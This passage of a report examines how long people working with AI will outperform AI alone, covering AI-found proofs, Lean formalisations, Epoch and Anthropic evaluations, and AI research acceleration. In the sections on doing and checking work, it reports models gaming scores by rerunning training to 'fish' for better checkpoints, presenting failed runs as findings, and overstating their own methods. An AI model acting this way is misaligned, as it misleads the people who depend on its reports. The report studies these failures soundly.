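Most of the experiments described so far gave people one kind of task and lasted minutes or hours. A research paper or a large piece of software takes longer and combines several kinds of work. Someone has to choose the problem, supply the background, do the work, check it and decide when it is good enough. AI may be better than people at some of these and worse at others, so a person could improve a project even if the AI is much better at most of it.

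In one computer science project from November 2026, people did very little of the work in the middle. The project concerned minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method that finds one in linear time, so that doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work, but it relied on random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a linear-time method without random choices, settling a question that had been open for decades. In their account of the work, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying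 and clarifying.

### Choosing the problem

The spanning tree problem was famous, so choosing it took no special insight. In the same month, an AI solved another problem that people had already chosen, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most researchers already doubted. Once someone has published a good question, any later AI can attempt it without that person's help. But Aaronson describes long-standing open problems as "dropping like flies", so mathematicians may soon need new ones.

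AI can also help to find the question, by turning a vague one into a precise claim. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) is an example. The mathematicians had shown how to find slightly fewer than k spanning trees with certain properties in a network, and asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could improve this. After a long exploration, it suggested that all k were possible and proposed an approach. The mathematicians then wrote a proof with a substantially different structure.

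Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes Claude as still well behind people at choosing goals. Anthropic also tested Claude on some of the smaller choices researchers make during a project. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude was about to take a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

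Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment in general. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both sets were typical, the researchers would have to choose badly in over two-thirds of their decisions for Claude to choose better than them more than half the time (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% is about 50%).

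A researcher who asked Claude for a second opinion, and knew when to take it, could do better than either working alone. But the researcher would have to recognise a detour before taking it, which is the routing problem again. The judge had an easier task because it had the outcome of the researcher's choice, though it could only estimate the outcome of Claude's.

### Supplying the background

AI can now collect much of a project's background by itself. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing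 the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic points out that people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar material in their heads.

In these cases, the background information was in code, logs and running systems, where Claude could find it. A person has more to add when an organisation's standards exist mainly in its employees' heads.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, encountered this when it tried to hand over some of its own work to AI. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and study design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help, so this tested AI alone on ordinary office work.

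Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The examples contained the background the model needed, but it didn't infer what they had in common. An employee might have fixed this by writing one rule about how much to put in a chart. The employee would then need to contribute only once, and the rule could improve every later chart.

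### Doing the work

In that first round, in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, which Epoch published in November. In that round, Claude Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

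The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round. But work can change quickly once a model does reach the standard. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

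The employee standard is demanding for a single attempt. Employees' first drafts often need revising too, so a model that falls short isn't necessarily worse than an employee judged by the same rule. The test also doesn't measure how well employees do with the models' help. An employee who corrected a model's draft should be able to reach the standard the model missed. But this saves time only if correcting the draft is quicker than starting afresh, and finding which fifth of the requirements a polished report has missed can be slow.

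Results on whole research projects vary even more. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem, roughly whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

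Agents did far worse in InnovationEval, a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a better way to improve a trained language model. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol apparently copied techniques it already knew, and achieved 35% of the published method's gains on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match its results, which suggests that agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

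This result may overstate how far ahead human researchers are, because Epoch chose a paper that had already succeeded, and most research ideas fail. Another human team with the same budget and instructions might have failed too. A list of theorems that AI has proved can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out the AI's failed attempts. It also doesn't show whether a mathematician working with the AI would have added anything.

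### Work that a program can check

AI needs the least human help on long projects when a program can check the result. In mathematics, this program is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips many obvious steps, while Lean requires every one. Rewriting a proof for Lean is the hard part, and people expected it to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem.

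Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The work involved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. Two DAPLab members helped build the platform Claude used, which tracks the dependencies between theorems so that many agents can work at the same time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

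In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the symmetries that mathematicians study. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts the length of the original proof at 15,000 pages. One participant on the Lean community's forum (2024) had thought it hopeless to get people to formalize such a long proof, but expected that AI might soon manage. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

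Unlike in the spanning tree paper, the agents in these projects started from proofs people had already found. The projects also needed much less human checking. If an agent gets a step wrong, Lean rejects it and the agent can try again. Nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems, because a misstated one can't help prove the final theorem.

A person still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone had entered a statement that covered only n = 4, a far easier theorem, Lean would have accepted a proof of that. Staff may have contributed more by directing the agents, but measuring how much would take a second run without their direction.

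Software could also take over the job of verifying an AI's proof, which Khanna and colleagues did. For *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which concerns another basic network problem, researchers used AI to develop some of the proofs and released Lean files for the results. Simplifying a proof is harder to hand over, because no program can tell whether people will find the new version easier to understand. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an algorithm and a proof about how hard the problem is, and the researchers then replaced parts of the algorithm with simpler ones. Other people can probably learn more from the simpler version, even if the AI's original was correct.

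A numerical score is a weaker check than Lean, because a useless method can get a good score by luck, whereas Lean will reject a wrong proof however many times it is submitted. In InnovationEval, both models repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation could make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If results vary randomly around a method's true performance, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

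Software is somewhere between the two. On SWE-bench, an AI has to fix a real bug in a way that passes the project's own tests, and in two years models went from solving a few per cent of the problems to nearly all of them. But code can pass every test and still be confusing or hard to maintain. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding-tool company Cognition, therefore grades a change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Fable 5.2. This suggests that passing a project's tests is much easier for AI than satisfying its maintainers. It doesn't show that people would do better, because maintainers also turn down changes that people wrote, and FrontierCode's tasks may be harder than SWE-bench's.

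Automatic checks can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed models' answers to six sets of physics problems. Most of the supposed errors they examined came from faulty grading, wrong reference answers or unclear questions. After they corrected or dropped the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one set rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The lower score would have been very misleading as evidence of a human advantage in physics, but the physicists did find mistakes in the test that the automatic grading could not.

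### Checking everything else

People still need to judge results that no program can check, because AI does not yet judge its own work reliably. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. In InnovationEval, both models' write-ups overstated how new and useful their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of having AI do it.

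AI's remaining mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. Almost anyone can look up a suspicious citation, but a reviewer can't notice that a report has missed its most interesting finding without knowing the subject well enough to have found it.

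People miss things too. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. Claude would still have missed the other two-thirds, so the case for using both human reviewers and Claude is good as long as they tend to catch different bugs.

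It is hard to say how much Anthropic's engineers add to Claude's work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions clearly succeeded without the engineer having to correct Claude, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and engineers chose the tasks and could step in, so the 76% doesn't measure how well Claude would do alone. The engineers' contribution is visible mainly in the other 24% of sessions, where Claude needed correcting or did not clearly succeed.

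A better test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a person steering them. *CentaurEval* made a similar comparison, but it used 2025 models and problems chosen because AI was bad at them.

Human review can also slow a project down. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that this overstates the productivity gain, but it says that reviewing the code has become a bottleneck. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project becomes ten times faster, but only faster review can speed it up further. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. A company in a hurry may therefore cut back on human review even where reviewers still improve the work.

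### What happens to people's expertise

Reviewers need expertise, and they may not acquire it if AI does the work that people used to learn from. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive. Nobody told them how to work with the AI, and the researchers found three styles in the consultants' nearly 5,000 exchanges. "Centaur" has a narrower meaning in that paper than elsewhere in this report.

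| Style | Share | Way of working | Result | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Constant exchange with the AI on every part | Persuasive, but less accurate than centaurs | Learned to work with AI and kept up their own field |
| Centaur | 14% | AI for selected parts, with the person in control of the method | Persuasive and the most accurate | Deepened their knowledge of the field |
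| Self-automator | 27% | AI did the whole job, with few or no changes | Less persuasive, and less accurate than centaurs | Gained neither |

Asking an AI to check its own answer can reinforce a mistake. Some of the cyborgs did this, as experts recommend, and the AI convinced them by confidently defending a wrong answer.

The self-automators' work was close to what GPT-4 would have produced alone, so the centaurs probably improved on the AI. But the consultants chose their own styles, and if the best analysts were the ones who kept control of the method, telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might achieve little. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might have recommended the right brand without help.

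The experiment gives only weak evidence that AI makes people lose skills. The self-automators missed a chance to learn from one task, which is different from getting worse at something they could already do. Researchers would have to follow people for months or years to find out whether their existing skills decline.

The worry that people will lose skills, or never develop them, by relying on AI is still reasonable. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If senior lawyers at Quinn Emanuel learned to judge arguments by writing memos, the junior lawyers who now check the AI's memos instead may never get as good as their seniors at improving them, even if the AI gets no better.

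## How long the advantage may last

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that software was already in its centaur phase, when a person working with AI does better than AI alone, and that this phase might be very brief. *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) discusses the interview, "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?" Amodei has a reason to exaggerate because his company sells the AI he was talking about, but he also sees its models before almost anyone else. The length of the phase depends on how fast AI improves and how far it must get ahead of an unaided person before that person's help stops improving its work.

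### Why it could be short

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

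Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). AI already needs the least help on such tasks, so faster progress on them may do little to shorten the time that a person working with AI remains better than AI alone at other work.

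In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, says she thinks Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She reasons that models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of their product, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that researchers get about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

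These figures are evidence that AI helps researchers, but they don't show how much of the research AI could do alone, or whether it would do it better than researchers working with AI. However, the researchers' success may shorten the time that people working with AI stay ahead of AI alone in other fields, because doctors, lawyers and designers will also use the models the researchers build.

AI might also take over AI research quite soon. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that a short trend will continue. Mowshowitz also acknowledges that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

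Falling prices are another reason to expect the advantage to be brief. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

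A lower AI price lets a buyer get more AI work for the cost of a person's time, though it doesn't make the AI more accurate. Suppose an AI report costs $6 and having a person check it costs $60. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, a report costs 46 cents, and the $60 for a check would buy 130 reports instead of ten. If a program can pick the best of them, this may well be better than one report and a check. But if only a person can tell which is best, the extra reports make that person's judgement more useful.

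The full cost of finished work probably falls more slowly than the benchmark figures suggest. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company must also pay for failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result.

### From matching a person to overtaking the pair

When AI first matches an unaided person at a task, the assisted person may still be ahead of both. Call that lead b, in points. Suppose AI then gains r points a year, and a share s of each gain also reaches the assisted person's score, because they are getting better advice. The lead shrinks by (1 − s)r points a year, so the time from matching the unaided person to the crossover is

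b / ((1 − s)r) years

Here are some results when half of AI's gains reach the assisted person:

| Lead when AI matches the unaided person | AI gains 5 points a year | AI gains 10 points a year | AI gains 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5 points | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10 points | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

An example of this is averaging a person's forecast with an AI's, as in the section on forecasting, because half of any improvement in the AI's score carries over to the average.

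The study of spinal X-rays described earlier provides a realistic starting point. The AI scored 78%, almost the same as unaided doctors, and assisted doctors scored 88%. If assisted doctors improved by half as much as the AI, the AI would have to gain 20 percentage points to catch up, and both would then score 98%. If assisted doctors stayed at 88% however good the AI became, it would need to gain only 10 points. The AI's progress would probably slow as it approached 100%, which would make the assisted doctors' advantage last longer.

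On some tests, AI has improved faster than in any column of the table. Margondai and colleagues report that when researchers created a graduate-level science test in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%. Leading models passed the experts within about a year, a gain of at least 26 points. At that rate, a ten-point lead would last about five months. They also find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. These were mostly well-defined tests, so five months is a better guide to exam-like work than to running a company.

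How long a person working with AI stays ahead of AI alone depends as much on the pace of AI improvement as on the size of the lead. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, an advantage that would have lasted four years lasts two. If the pace doubles again after a year, the advantage lasts a year and a half in total. The duration also depends on the share of AI's gains that people can use. Raising that share from a half to nine-tenths makes the advantage last five times as long, although the lead would be small for much of that time.

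### What forecasters have predicted

No survey seems to have asked experts when AI alone will overtake a person working with AI. Surveys usually ask when AI will match or beat people. In late 2023, for example, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. The survey predates most of the progress this report describes, so that date is probably too late. There are also reasons why a date like this can't stand in for the date when AI alone overtakes a person working with AI.

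It is easier for AI to beat an unaided worker than a worker who uses AI. In the calculation above, when half of AI's gains reach the assisted person, AI matches the unaided person exactly halfway through the period in which the pair is ahead. A forecast of when AI will match people at a task is therefore too early as a forecast of when AI alone will overtake a person working with AI at that task.

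But the survey's question covered every task. AI alone could overtake people working with AI at most kinds of work long before it could do every task. So the survey's date could be earlier or later than the date when AI alone overtakes, for example, accountants who use AI, and the answers don't show which.

Some people have made more relevant predictions, such as Nielsen's about his videos (two years) and Edwards's about accountants, doctors and lawyers (a decade). Each is one person's opinion, and people who follow the field closely have recently underestimated its speed. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's central estimate.

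### Why it could be long

*The Impossible Backhand* argues that AI is making human expertise more valuable. Its author's colleague, who had played tennis at a good junior level, watched a realistic AI video of a match and immediately noticed a stroke that no real player uses. The author thinks AI will keep making errors like this because three things push its work towards the average: language models choose probable words, the people who rate their answers prefer familiar ones, and models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote.

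This may help explain why AI's stories and ideas resemble one another, but it doesn't show that their quality is limited. AI found a method for spanning trees that computer scientists had failed to find for decades, which a system that could produce only typical answers would not have done. The essay also cites a leading model's score of 37.5% on a very hard exam in February 2026, compared with roughly 90% for experts in each subject. Such a gap can close quickly, as it did on the graduate-level science test.

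The essay's better evidence is a study of stock analysts that used 18 years of data. AI alone beat the analysts in 54.5% of cases, and a combination of the two beat AI alone in nearly 55%. This is evidence of complementarity, though the combination was no better than AI alone in the other 45%. The combination also made about 90% fewer extreme errors than the analysts alone, which shows that AI helped the analysts but doesn't show whether they improved on AI alone.

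Private information is a stronger reason to expect the advantage to last a long time, because it can improve results however well AI reasons. In the MIT model described earlier, AI alone never overtakes a person working with AI if at least half of the person's evidence remains unavailable to it, though the person's lead may become tiny. Some evidence will be hard for AI to collect. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, which suggests they aren't ready to examine patients.

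However, the person who collects the information doesn't have to make the decision. A nurse can feel a patient's abdomen and type the findings into an AI, which can then make the diagnosis. The findings become part of the AI's instructions, so this still counts as the AI working alone. Private information gives a person working with AI an advantage only if they can't put it into words or have a reason not to share it.

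Being able to state a goal at the start keeps a person involved but doesn't make them a better editor of the result. An architect's clients, for example, decide what they want from a house but don't usually improve the drawings. But when people discover what they want only by seeing a draft, their corrections do improve the work. AI could reduce this advantage by asking better questions before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues complain that current benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, so developers have had little reason to make AI good at asking questions.

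AI's weakness at open-ended work is another possible reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The rejections show that AI alone fell short of the standard, but not that people add something. For that, the reviewers would also have to prefer papers that researchers wrote with the same agents, and at present they probably would.

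It is less clear how long this weakness will last. Margondai and colleagues describe an older comparison on AI research tasks in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In Anthropic's more recent experiment, agents did better than two researchers who had a week. But the problem had a scoring rule, so the result fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that the gap between the two kinds of work is growing.

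People can also learn to use AI better, which would increase both their lead and the share of AI's gains that reaches them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts' work came closer to experts' standard when a language model commented on their drafts. When experts let the model write the draft, their work got worse because the draft anchored them. Experts could avoid that loss by writing the first draft themselves.

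But people have to learn quickly, since someone who knows where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next. They may also lose skills, as the previous section discussed, which would make the crossover come sooner. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who got used to AI help in finding growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, so AI may not have caused the fall. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, which is a more hopeful precedent.

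### Staying involved without improving the work

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform rather than protect the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

This is a good reason to expect people to keep their roles for a long time, but it is not evidence that they will improve the results. If a hospital takes five years to change its procedures, its doctors will go on reading scans for five years whether they make the AI's readings better or worse. Usage figures have the same limitation. Kulveit and colleagues report that 52% of tasks in Anthropic's usage data now count as AI helping a person, up from 47% in 2025, but this doesn't show whether people could have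 left the AI to work alone.

The word "centaur" can hide this distinction. Saghafian and Idan think the future of AI in many applications lies with centaurs, but their definition includes models that learned from human intuition in training. A language model working alone may already qualify, so their prediction could come true even if people no longer improved its finished answers.

Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, explains how people could remain worth employing even when AI is better at everything they do. Suppose a law firm has one AI system and one employee, who can do this much in an hour:

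| | Contracts | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 24 |
| Employee | 1 | 6 |

Suppose an employee and an AI both work eight hours a day, and their firm must answer 48 letters. If the AI does everything, it spends two hours on the letters and writes 72 contracts in the other six. If the employee answers the letters, the AI can write contracts all day and finishes 96. The employee is slower at both jobs, but in the time each takes to answer a letter, the AI could write half a contract and the employee only a sixth of one.

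The firm gains 24 contracts a day by employing a person to write letters, which frees the AI to work on contracts. The contracts are no better than before, and the letters may be worse than the AI's would be. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people in work long after AI alone becomes better than a person working with AI, but without giving them any part in improving what AI does.

It doesn't guarantee good pay either. The employee saves the firm two hours of AI time a day. If that time costs $100 an hour, the employee's day is worth at most $200 to the firm. If the price fell 13-fold over a year, the day would then be worth at most about $15. The price might fall less if other businesses found valuable uses for the same computers, and the argument holds only while AI time is scarce.

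Legal responsibility can keep people involved too. A patient can sue a doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence, so a law may require a doctor to approve each diagnosis. This gives the patient someone to hold to account, which is valuable even if the diagnosis is no more accurate. The requirement may also give the doctor a reason to check carefully. But if the AI is very accurate, a law that gave every doctor the final say could make the results worse, because doctors could overrule correct diagnoses.

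Many people also want humans to stay in charge of important decisions for its own sake. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI designed to replace people will leave humanity disempowered. Someone who shares this concern can reasonably prefer a slightly worse decision by an elected official to a better one by a machine. A high score for AI doesn't refute this view, because the view is about who should decide.

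Human control can sometimes also improve results. If human review of 10,000 AI decisions adds 100 ordinary mistakes but prevents one disaster as harmful as 500 of those mistakes, the review is worthwhile. A test on a few hundred cases, however, would probably show only the added mistakes. The case for review is stronger when people are less certain that an AI will behave well in unusual situations.

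People can keep control of an AI system without redoing every decision it makes. In Kulveit and colleagues' example of self-driving cars, staff monitor the fleet and regulators set the rules while the car drives itself. An organisation could likewise give someone the power to stop an AI system or hear appeals without asking them to review each answer.

### Measuring the crossover

Much of this uncertainty exists because few researchers measure people, AI and the two together on the same tasks. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations to fill this gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, such an evaluation specifies who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, how much time and computing they can use, and how to score the result. It can also record how they worked together.

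Varying the amount of human time, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula from the first section allows, could show a crossover approaching. Here are invented scores for two generations of a model, with the same computing budget:

| Human time per task | This year's model | Next year's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 86 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 82 |

More human time might always help with this year's model, while with next year's, a ten-minute check might raise the score by two points and an hour's work might lower it by two. A study that tested only the hour would wrongly conclude that people had nothing left to add, when the problem was that they did too much. In *CentaurEval*, Luo and colleagues tested a range of human involvement, using five models and four levels of intervention.

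The choice of tasks would matter in any such evaluation, as it did in *CentaurEval*. The Stanford researchers suggest either opening existing benchmarks to human-AI teams or designing new tasks around collaboration. New tasks may be better for improving AI as a partner, but a representative sample of ordinary work would be better for finding when AI alone overtakes human-AI teams, since tasks designed for collaboration will tend to make it look useful.

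Cost is the main obstacle to measuring the crossover. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of AI alone for basic screening, simulated people for trying out ways of collaborating, and real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show less bias and fatigue than real users. This is a serious problem because whether people improve on AI's work depends largely on the mistakes they make when checking it.

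The speed of AI progress also makes the advantage hard to study. METR already finds that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If a study with real participants takes six months and their lead over AI alone lasts nine, the result will be nearly out of date when it appears.

Repeating the same evaluation would show how the advantage is changing, and that trend can be informative even when the latest scores are old. Suppose AI alone scores 70 in the first round and assisted people score 80. Six months later, with a new model, the scores are 78 and 84. The lead has shrunk from ten points to six, and at that rate it would disappear in another nine months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is still preparing its own evaluations, so there are no first-round results yet for most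 kinds of work.
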